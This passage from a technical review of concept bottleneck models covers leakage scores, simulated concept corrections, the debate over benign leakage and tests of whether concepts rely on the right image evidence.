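Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the scores on two artificial encoders with five mildly correlated concepts. The pure encoder produced a random number between 0.95 and 1 for a concept that was present and between 0 and 0.05 for one that was absent. The impure encoder used the same two ranges but divided each into 16 slices, and the slice a number fell in indicated which of the other four concepts were present. Both encoders had perfect concept accuracy.

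| Score | Pure encoder | Impure encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99% | 99.50% |

DCI, the score that the GlanceNets experiments adapted, barely changed. Oracle impurity rose clearly, but less than it should have. Each impure value contained enough information to recover all five concepts, and the score would have been about 75% if the small networks had extracted all of it. The score therefore depends on how much these networks extract. Niche impurity was high even for the pure encoder, largely because the concepts were correlated and this score does not subtract a baseline for the correlation.

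The same researchers also linked impurity to the effect of corrections. They trained two models on images of simple shapes, one with probabilities and one with logits. The models had similar accuracy on concepts and labels, but random corrections helped the probability model and harmed the logit model, which had the higher impurity on both scores.

Researchers still use the two scores to compare models, for instance in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). Neither score can detect an encoder that gets the right value from the wrong part of the image, because both compare outputs with labels and never alter the image. In an experiment from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), both scores indicated no impurity in models that differed widely in how much they relied on the wrong part of the image.

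### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues objected that oracle impurity ignores the label, although extra information about the label helps a model most. They proposed one score for leakage about the label and another for leakage between concepts. Both use entropy, written $H$, which is the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits.

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the encoder's value reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. Let $U(a) = I(a; y)/H(y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the label that a value $a$ removes. Then

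$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; U(\hat{c}_i) - U(c_i)\right)$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison for a pair of concepts. Let $R(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ be the information that two values share, scaled by their entropies. Then

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; R(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\right)$$

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of different concepts. Both range from 0 to 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because a value that reveals less than the true concept does indicates poor learning rather than leakage.

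For the two-concept example, CTL takes four steps:

1. The label is "yes" in three cases out of four, so $H(y) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.811$ bits.
2. If the true concept 1 is present, the label is certain. If it is absent, the label is a coin toss, worth one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $I(c_1; y) \approx 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$.
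3. The encoder's output for concept 1 always determines the label, so no uncertainty remains and $I(\hat{c}_1; y) \approx 0.811$.
4. $\text{CTL}_1 \approx 0.811/0.811 - 0.311/0.811 \approx 0.62$. Concept 2 gives the same result, so the model's CTL is also about 0.62.

ICL takes three:

1. The true concepts are independent, so $I(c_1; c_2) = 0$.
2. Each output is 0.1 a quarter of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0.9 half the time, so its entropy is $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 1.5$ bits. The four pairs of outputs are all different and equally likely, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. Hence $I(\hat{c}_1; \hat{c}_2) = 1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit.
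3. $\text{ICL}_{12} = 1/\sqrt{1.5 \times 1.5} - 0 \approx 0.67$.

Parisini and colleagues trained real models on this task. In a soft model with weak concept supervision ($\lambda = 0.01$), the value for concept 1 strongly predicted both the label and the other concept.

A model's CTL is an average over its concepts, so it can hide one that leaks badly. With CUB's 112 concepts, such a concept adds less than 0.01 to the average. The scores for individual concepts are therefore more useful for deciding which ones are safe to correct. Versions of the ICL formula also differ. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both terms of ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts, which can change the result when the true concepts are correlated.

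### Testing the scores with simulated corrections

To check whether CTL and ICL measure anything that matters, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the damage that corrections do. Their intervention score is

$$S_{int} = a_{\text{ref}} - a_{\text{corrected}}$$

Here $a_{\text{corrected}}$ is the model's label accuracy after every concept is set to its true value, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts. Subtracting from this reference avoids counting errors caused by an incomplete concept list or an overly simple predictor as leakage. In the two-concept example, a predictor trained on both true concepts would be right every time, so $S_{int} = 1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

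As in the tests by Koh and colleagues, a program made the corrections and no users took part. The program replaced every concept at once, which a radiologist or birdwatcher would not do. A leakage score that predicts $S_{int}$ therefore predicts how a label predictor reacts to a complete set of stored labels, not whether people understand or correct leaky models less well.

The first comparison used pairs of models with almost identical accuracy:

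| Data set | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | $S_{int}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table of numbers | Soft / logit, both $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 0.301 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ / $0.5$ | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ / $0.01$ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0.674 |

Both 3D-shape models looked perfect, yet one lost about two-thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts. In all three pairs, CTL and ICL identified the model that corrections made worse. Oracle impurity did not, because its value varied too much between retrainings of its small networks for the differences to be significant.

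The second check used hard models, which Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to zero for all of them. Oracle impurity was well above zero, about as high as in the leaky models, and niche impurity was also high. In the matched pairs, niche impurity tended to be lower for the leakier model.

The hard-model check is less decisive on CUB than it looks, because CTL measures leakage relative to the concept labels, which on CUB are majority-vote labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the concept values of a jointly trained model. It identified the species 69.0% of the time from the soft values and 68.5% after rounding. When they gave classifiers the original annotations of each photograph, the best one reached only 37.5%. Those annotations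 are noisy, so 37.5% is a rough guide rather than an upper limit. Still, a hard concept on CUB can have a CTL of zero and carry much more information about the species than annotators recorded from the photograph.

For the third check, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with different values of $\lambda$ on eight data sets and correlated each leakage score with $S_{int}$. Six of the data sets were synthetic, and the other two were CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a label of benign or malignant.

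| Data set | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy table, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 2D shapes, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2D shapes, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
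| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than oracle impurity on every data set, and it was the only score with a significant correlation on all eight. In Parisini and colleagues' own results, ICL did slightly worse than oracle impurity on three of the shape data sets, although they say that both of their scores systematically outperform it. CTL accounts for only about half of the variation in $S_{int}$ on CUB (a correlation of 0.72) and about a quarter on HAM10K, the only medical data set (0.49).

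Almudévar and colleagues judged oracle impurity more favourably. Its rank correlation with the information about withheld factors was 0.89 on CUB and between 0.66 and 0.90 on the other four data sets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Parisini and colleagues, who varied the training of two similar model designs and measured damage from corrections. Almudévar and colleagues compared different designs and measured hidden information directly. Oracle impurity may be good enough to rank designs that differ greatly but too noisy to help a developer choose $\lambda$.

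### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to study four causes of leakage.

The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Raising $\lambda$ further eventually stopped some models from learning the task. On the toy table, only three in five training runs reached 90% label accuracy at values of 10 and above. On other data, leakage rose again in some models as $\lambda$ increased.

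Leakage also depends on the format of the concepts. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a probability or a logit can hold far more. Logit models leaked more than soft models even at the best $\lambda$ for each, perhaps because a logit has no upper or lower limit.

Incomplete concept lists also encourage leakage, which is consistent with the missing-concept experiment. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from all five of their basic data sets and compared soft models at three levels of supervision. Leakage was higher with the shorter list in 14 of 15 comparisons. On CUB, they kept 22 of the 112 concepts, which lowered the reference accuracy from 100% to 83.6%. Strong supervision did not generally prevent the extra leakage.

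The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor can't represent, training can lead the encoder to compute the combination and store the result in the concept values. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons when the task was made non-linear and the predictor stayed linear. This weakens the case for choosing a linear predictor for its readable weights, because the concept values they multiply may no longer mean what their names suggest.

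To avoid these problems, Parisini and colleagues recommend training label predictors on the true concepts before building the full model. The concept list is probably incomplete if even a flexible predictor does badly, whereas the predictor is too simple if only a linear one does. They regard any remaining leakage as a loss of interpretability, although *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is benign.

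### Estimating information from limited data

In the two-concept example, every probability is known. With a real encoder, outputs rarely repeat exactly, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of images. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, examined how well this works for a different measure:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

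This measure is the information that the encoder's values add about the label once all the true concepts are known. It can differ sharply from CTL, which compares each value with its own concept. In the two-concept example, the true concepts determine the label completely, so the measure is zero while CTL is 0.62. The measure would therefore not reveal that confirming concept 1 can ruin the answer. In the toy problem with a missing concept, the true values leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label, so the measure could reach 0.5 bits.

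Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the encoder's values. The estimated leakage is the difference between the classifiers' average losses. They tested this method on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, using 30 levels in each setting and five runs per level.

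The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but their reliability depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable estimates. Those from a neural network with one hidden layer became erratic when the data were noisy. Random forests did worst, and their estimates often hardly changed with the true leakage. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs predicts worse than the one with fewer. More data and less noise made the estimates more stable.

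A leakage score therefore depends partly on the classifier used to estimate it, and papers that use different classifiers may not have comparable results. Makonnen and colleagues used only synthetic data, so they could not show how large the errors would be on photographs. CTL and ICL don't require training a classifier because they are estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. This method has its own bias, which changes with the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues could not apply the two scores to models that represent each concept as a vector.

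### Leakage that corrections don't reveal

The two-concept example also shows why a model can leak and still respond well to corrections. If the encoder stays the same but the label predictor adds the encoder's two outputs and answers "yes" when the total is above 0.5, accuracy is 100% before any correction and stays there whether a user corrects one concept or both. $S_{int}$ is therefore zero, but CTL is still 0.62 because it depends only on the encoder. CTL measures the extra information that a label predictor could use, even when, as here, the predictor doesn't need it.

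Parisini and colleagues treat damage from corrections as a sure sign of leakage in ordinary models, but they don't treat its absence as proof that a model is clean. In other designs, corrections can fail for different reasons. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probabilistic variant to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, but it put every robot in the same class, and corrections rarely changed the answer. The encoder could not recognise two of the three body parts that determined the type, so it had learned nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent". Because those vectors held too little information about the concept, swapping one for the other had almost no effect.

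Concept embedding models, whose label predictor works from vectors, are the hardest to judge by their response to corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that label accuracy in these models rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and did not track concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the probabilities shown to the user, but the vectors then also held more information about other concepts. CTL calculated from those probabilities would therefore suggest that the model was improving, although the label predictor doesn't work from the probabilities alone.

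These models can nevertheless have an $S_{int}$ of zero. This may be partly because they are trained with corrections. For a photograph of a raven, a correct intervention on the concept "large size" always selects the vector for "present", so the encoder can put extra evidence for "raven" into that vector and leave it out of the one for "absent". When a user corrects the size, the answer improves partly because the selected vector contains this extra evidence about the species. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on CUB and the toy table, mainly in models with strong supervision and frequent corrections during training, but not on the other three data sets.

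Saralajew and colleagues measured how well an embedding model's visible concept values explain its accuracy on CUB. The model identified 76.9% of species, while a linear classifier given only its concept probabilities identified 69.7%. When they trained the model on the annotations of individual photographs instead of the majority-vote labels, the model reached 67.5% and the classifier 52.2%, which doubled the gap. A classifier given the embedding vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors, which users don't see.

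## The dispute over whether leakage makes a model less interpretable

Most researchers who measure leakage want to remove it. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, first author of the paper that introduced the oracle and niche impurity scores, has since argued for keeping some of it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that it doesn't always make a model less interpretable. Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view, especially for medicine and other high-risk uses.

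### The case for allowing some leakage

A label predictor that receives only clean concept values can't use anything the concept list omits. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. Large pretrained models can generate concept lists automatically, but classifiers built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability, and concludes that models without leakage will be impractical for most real tasks.

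On CUB, Marcou and colleagues found that a hard model loses accuracy when it has few concepts. With all 112 concepts, it identified the species correctly 69.6% of the time, about as often as an ordinary network. With only 22, it was right 47.9% of the time, against 64.8% for the ordinary network. The missing concepts explain only part of that shortfall. A linear classifier given the true values of the same 22 concepts was right 84.9% of the time, so the short list still separates most species. The hard model does much worse because its encoder makes mistakes, and a short list probably has fewer other concepts to compensate for each mistake. A better encoder might therefore recover some accuracy without leakage, although 84.9% is an optimistic ceiling because it relies on majority-vote labels.

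Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that many papers say leakage makes a model uninterpretable without defining interpretability, so no observation could prove the claim wrong. The position paper instead compares leaky and leak-free models on proxies for interpretability that researchers already use: concept accuracy, response to corrections and the weights of the label predictor.

### Benign leakage

The position paper calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without getting in the way of corrections. To define this, it splits the representation of each concept $i$ into a part that a correction changes, $\bar{c}_i$, and a residual that a correction leaves alone, $r_i$. In a hybrid model, $\bar{c}_i$ is the named unit, and all the concepts share one residual, the unnamed units. Write $r$ for all the residuals together and $c_{-i}$ for every concept except $i$. Leakage is benign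 if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the residual holds all the information about the label that the input contains and the true concepts lack, so $I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$.
- Localisation: the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, so $I(y; \bar{c}_i \mid r_i, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$.

In the toy problem with three concepts, one of which is missing from the list, a residual that stores the missing concept removes the remaining 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, so sufficiency holds exactly. Localisation holds only roughly, because the first true concept adds 0.31 bits of information about the label when only the second is known, but 0.5 bits when the residual is also known. The definition doesn't specify how large a mismatch is acceptable.

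To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. A program replaces every predicted concept with its true value, and the term is the label loss that remains:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y(f(c, r), y)\right]$$

The link to sufficiency takes three steps:

1. With the true concepts in place, the lowest average loss that any label predictor can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label, $H(y \mid c, r)$.
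2. This equals $H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$.
3. The first term depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing $I(y; r \mid c)$, the information that sufficiency requires.

The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum. It also assumes that corrections change only the concept part, so it takes localisation for granted. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true concept in one place, reading it there is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

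One experiment supports this idea. During training, 22 units of an otherwise ordinary network were overwritten with true concept values to calculate $L_{int}$, but the loss had no term for predicting concepts. The network still learned to respond to corrections, and the 22 units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

### The experiment with 22 concepts

The main comparison in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* is between two models trained on CUB with 22 concepts, which make up 7 of the 28 attribute groups. One is a hybrid model, trained with $L_{int}$, that has 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones. The other is an independently trained model, which should leak very little. Both have linear label predictors, so their weights are comparable.

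For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights and counted how many were also in an independent model's top five. The last column gives the average count. The independent model's own entry is the average overlap between two versions of it trained from different random starting points.

| Model | Concept AUC | Species accuracy | Shared top-five units |
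|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with $L_{int}$ | 93.65% | 73.31% | 4.31 |
| Independent | 93.90% | 47.61% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid, without $L_{int}$ | – | – | 2.01 |

The treated hybrid predicted concepts about as well as the independent model and predicted species far better. Correcting its concepts also improved its accuracy. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, which suggests that it was using information beyond those 22 concepts. The leaky hybrid does at least as well as the leak-free independent model on these proxies, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

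The extra loss term matters most when the residual is large. Marcou and colleagues trained their own hybrid on CUB with 22 concepts. With 20 unnamed units, the model responded to corrections whether or not its training loss included a version of $L_{int}$. With 500 units and no such term, corrections barely changed its accuracy.

The $L_{int}$ term can't preserve leaked information that a correction erases. A jointly trained soft model has no separate residual, so it can store extra information only in the concept values, which corrections overwrite. On an animal image dataset, using 9 of its 85 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that the first corrections still lowered these models' accuracy, even when the models were trained with $L_{int}$.

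### What weight overlap leaves out

An overlap of 4.31 out of 5 is far above the roughly 0.05 expected if five of the hybrid's 522 units were picked at random, so the hybrid's label predictor gives its largest weights to nearly the same named concepts as the independent model's. Espinosa Zarlenga also varied the number of top weights and found a similar pattern.

But a top-five list ignores the hybrid's other 517 weights for each species. Suppose five named concepts each add 2 to a species' score, while 500 unnamed units each add 0.05. The named concepts fill the top five and contribute 10 points, but the unnamed units contribute 25. An unnamed unit with a small weight can also contribute a lot if its value is large, because a unit's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value.

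The accuracy figures suggest that the hidden information matters a great deal. The hybrid's accuracy is 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so on at least a quarter of all the photographs the hybrid must have been right and the independent model wrong. The two models recognise the concepts about equally well and give the most weight to the same ones, so most of the difference probably comes from the unnamed units. Someone who read only the five leading concepts would not see what decided those cases.

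Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, offer a more direct test. They run the model once as usual and once with its unnamed units cut off from the photograph, for instance by averaging over the values those units take across the training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree:

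$$\text{SIS} = P(\hat{y}_{\text{normal}} = \hat{y}_{\text{concepts only}})$$

A model that scores 100% would give the same answers from its concepts alone. Debot and Marra call this property representation interpretability and distinguish it from functional interpretability, which requires only that the calculation be readable. For example, a linear predictor that copies its answer from one unnamed unit is readable, but its concepts don't explain the answer.

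In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy had low scores, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. They then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two answers. In a linear model that judged whether faces in celebrity photographs were young, the penalty moved much of the total weight from unnamed units to named concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

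Debot and Marra point out that a model's good response to corrections doesn't show how much it relies on its unnamed units, and Espinosa Zarlenga did not report a score for this reliance in the hybrid. Neither weight overlap nor the independence score involves a user. To find out whether people can follow the hybrid, researchers would have to show them its concepts and weights and ask them to predict its answers.

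### The case against hidden information

The model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy illustrates Parisini and colleagues' concern. If its value for tumour grade also carries hidden information about the cancer's spread, a clinician can neither fully check the model's reasoning nor safely correct the grade.

A hybrid with a separate residual makes corrections safer because they don't change the residual, but part of the model's reasoning remains hidden. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, that experts often explain their decisions only partially, and that no model, whether it leaks or not, can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts.

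That last point holds for the correct answer but not for the model's own answer. A hard model that uses only the biopsy concepts may recommend the wrong treatment, but its recommendation follows entirely from those concepts. The clinician can reconstruct it, see that it ignores spread, and overrule it if a scan shows that the cancer has spread. A leaky model may be right more often, but the clinician can't tell whether its recommendation already reflects the spread. Which model leads to better treatment depends on what the clinician knows and does, which none of these experiments measured.

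The charge of unfalsifiability doesn't apply to every critic of leakage. Parisini and colleagues define interpretability by whether outputs are traceable, so the hybrid fails their standard as soon as its unnamed units affect an answer. This makes the claim that leakage reduces interpretability true almost by definition, but we learn little about users from it. Debot and Marra's score makes the claim easier to test, because hidden information that never changes an answer doesn't lower the score.

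Researchers also disagree about what counts as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy above the best that any predictor could achieve from the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(0,\; \text{accuracy}_{\text{model}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{best}})$$

It exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. The hybrid would score zero even without the exemption, because its 73.31% is below the 84.9% that Marcou and colleagues obtained from 22 true concepts. The position paper counts the hybrid as leaky because its unnamed units carry information about the species.

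The two sides also give different practical advice. Espinosa Zarlenga compares a leaky concept model with a leak-free one and prefers whichever is more accurate. Parisini and colleagues would use neither when the concept list is incomplete and nobody can extend it, because they conclude that such a task doesn't suit a concept-based model. They accept, however, that some leakage may be tolerable, depending on the use, when a model relies mainly on its concepts.

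### A correct intervention that makes the prediction worse

In October 2026, researchers from both sides published a paper together, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Its co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a senior author of the paper by Parisini and colleagues. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help.

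They measure intervention harm as the increase in average loss after a correction. Let $S$ be the set of corrected concepts and $R_S$ the average loss once those concepts have their true values and the residual stays fixed. Then

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_\varnothing$ is the loss before any correction. A positive value means that true information made the predictions worse. The theorem states that this harm can exceed any limit even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

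The proof uses one known concept $c$ and one hidden factor $u$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a number, $y = c + bu$, where $b$ sets how much the hidden factor matters. The encoder gets the concept wrong with a small probability $p$. The residual does not store $u$ itself. It stores whether $u$ differs from the encoder's predicted concept, $r = \hat{c} \oplus u$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. The label predictor reverses this step to recover $u$:

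$$f(\hat{c}, r) = \hat{c} + b(\hat{c} \oplus r)$$

Before any correction, it always recovers $u$ correctly, even if $\hat{c}$ is wrong, because the residual was computed from that same wrong value.

Applied to the biopsy example, with invented numbers, $c$ could mean a high tumour grade, $u$ could mean that the cancer has spread, and $y$ could be a score for how intensive the treatment should be. Let $b$ be 10. A patient with a high-grade tumour that has spread should score 11, but the encoder misses the high grade:

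| | Grade | Residual | Recovered value for spread | Predicted score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The clinician's correction is right, but the label predictor now compares the old residual with the new grade and predicts that the cancer has not spread. The recommended treatment changes from nearly right to far too weak.

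If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, while sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. This increase in error equals $(b^2 - 1)p$, so it grows with $b$. A smaller $p$ reduces the shortfall in sufficiency.

The harm is unbounded in absolute terms, but a larger $b$ also increases the scale of the label. The harm divided by the label's variance, $(b^2 + 1)/4$, never exceeds $4p$, so this ratio shrinks as sufficiency improves. The model is wrong with probability $p$ both before and after the correction, but the correction makes its errors much larger.

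Training with $L_{int}$ should also avoid this example, because a residual that stored $u$ directly would make every corrected prediction exactly right. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are too weak to define harmless leakage, not that $L_{int}$ fails. Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that properties of the representation alone can't ensure a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on how the label predictor uses the representation.

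### Correcting only some of the concepts

$L_{int}$ has a different weakness. It measures the loss only after every concept has been set to its true value, but a user with a list of 50 concepts would probably correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish endpoint harm, which occurs after a full intervention, from partial harm, which occurs when only some concepts have been corrected. A model can show partial harm without endpoint harm.

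To prevent this, each further correction should leave the average loss no higher than before, so $R_{S \cup \{i\}} \le R_S$ for every set $S$ and every remaining concept $i$. Verghese and colleagues turned this requirement into a monotonic training loss:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\right]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$. The penalty is zero when the next correction helps or changes nothing. Fifty concepts have $2^{50}$ subsets, so training samples a few random corrections at a time. The penalty adjusts the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less faithfully.

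Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 hybrids on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. They tested all 120 orders in which the five concepts can be corrected. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. $L_{int}$ removed the endpoint harm on average, but partial harm remained. Adding $L_{mono}$ cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Used alone, $L_{mono}$ reduced endpoint harm less than $L_{int}$ did. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders both grew as the label depended more on hidden concepts.

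For CUB, they drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrids on each list. They then simulated corrections in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With $L_{int}$, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but partial harm was still common:

| Training | Largest partial harm, average | Orders with some partial harm | Species accuracy |
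|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{int}$ | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| $L_{int}$ and $L_{mono}$ | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by 92.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. About half the orders still included a harmful step, but Verghese and colleagues counted any step that raised the loss by more than 0.00000001, so many of those steps may be trivial. The original harm was also small, since a rise of 0.0054 in this loss lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct species by about half a percent of its value, on a geometric average. Some of the harm may also come from the program's use of labels for individual photographs. These labels are noisy, so some of the "corrections" may have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

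The simulated corrections came in random order, while a real user might start with the most obvious mistakes. Some partly corrected lists may also describe impossible birds, for instance when a program changes one colour but not a related one. Verghese and colleagues suggest that such unfamiliar combinations cause part of the harm.

They also kept the residual fixed during corrections, whereas Marcou and colleagues' model updates its unnamed units when a concept changes. On CUB with 22 concepts, that model's accuracy rose from 68.2% to above 90% once every concept was corrected. The results cover only the endpoint and the average over random corrections, so they don't rule out that accuracy falls when concepts are corrected in particular orders.

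Low intervention harm also does not guarantee that corrections are useful. In the CUB test with $L_{int}$, supplying the true values of all 50 concepts improved the loss by only 0.0019. A model that ignored its named concepts would have no intervention harm and would satisfy the monotonic condition perfectly, but users could not correct its predictions by changing those concepts.

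## Tests of grounding: whether a concept responds to the right evidence

A concept's value can match its label on every test image and still come from the wrong evidence. Suppose an encoder recognises ravens by their heavy bills and outputs "black wings" for each one. It will be right about the wings without using them. Tests of grounding try to detect this, and they address three separate questions:

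- Presence: does the photograph show black wings when the model predicts them?
- Location: did the encoder use the part of the image that contains the wings?
- Response: if only the wings turned white, would the predicted value fall?

The raven encoder passes the test for presence but fails the tests for location and response. Knab and colleagues distinguish grounding, which is how a model detects a concept in data, from semantics, which covers the choice of concepts and what they mean. Ordinary training does little to ensure grounding. Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that no training signal ties a concept to a particular area of the image. The loss measures only whether the concept's value is right, regardless of which pixels produced it.

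### Labels for the species, not the photograph

A test of whether a concept is present in a photograph needs labels that describe that photograph, but CUB's usual labels describe the species. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the original annotators also rated their certainty about each attribute, from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely), but the majority vote overrides these individual judgments even when a body part is out of view.

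Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, compared the labels of individual photographs with the species labels. Across the usual 112 concepts, the two agreed 82.5% of the time, but most of those labels are "absent", which makes agreement easy. For 17 of the attributes, the researchers also looked only at photographs whose species has the attribute according to the vote, and agreement there was 57.5%. Hidden body parts probably explain some of the mismatch. Worker errors and real differences within a species, such as those between males and females, could explain more.

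Species labels distort every score that relies on them. Bader and colleagues trained an independent model whose concepts matched the species labels 96.7% of the time, far more often than the workers' own labels did. An encoder can achieve this by identifying the species and predicting the attributes of parts that are out of view, because those predictions are scored as correct. An encoder that output "black wings" only when the wings were visible would score lower. Location tests have no right answer for a hidden part, and leakage scores and simulated corrections on CUB depend on the same species labels. Labels for individual photographs avoid this problem but bring back the noise that the vote removes.

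### Heat maps of the evidence

Early tests of whether concepts respond to the right part of an image gave poor results. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. Their main method, integrated gradients, turns a reference image such as random noise into the photograph step by step and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept value. The models predicted the concepts "wing pattern" and "leg colour" correctly, but the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both a joint and an independent model, and none of three saliency methods marked the leg for "leg colour". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and found that the bird's eye often influenced seemingly unrelated concepts.

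Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, and a handful of maps can't show how common the failure is. In an experiment on the knee x-rays that doesn't depend on maps, they trained models with only one concept each. For the last of the ten concepts, the true value alone predicted severity with an error of 0.80. A joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as good as a joint model with all ten (0.42), so its one unit must have responded to evidence beyond the concept it was named after. An independently trained model had an error of 0.79, almost no improvement over using the true value.

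### Scores for presence and location

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) developed scores for the presence and location of concepts. They tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to an already trained network. For each concept, a program uses roughly 100 example images to find the direction in the network's internal values that best separates images with the concept from images without it. A new photograph's position along that direction is its value for that concept, and a linear layer predicts the species from these values.

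Their existence score asks whether the concepts that mattered most are present. Rank the concepts by their contribution to the predicted species, which is weight times value. Let $q_1, \dots, q_l$ be the top $l$ concepts and $\Lambda$ the set that the labels mark as present. Then

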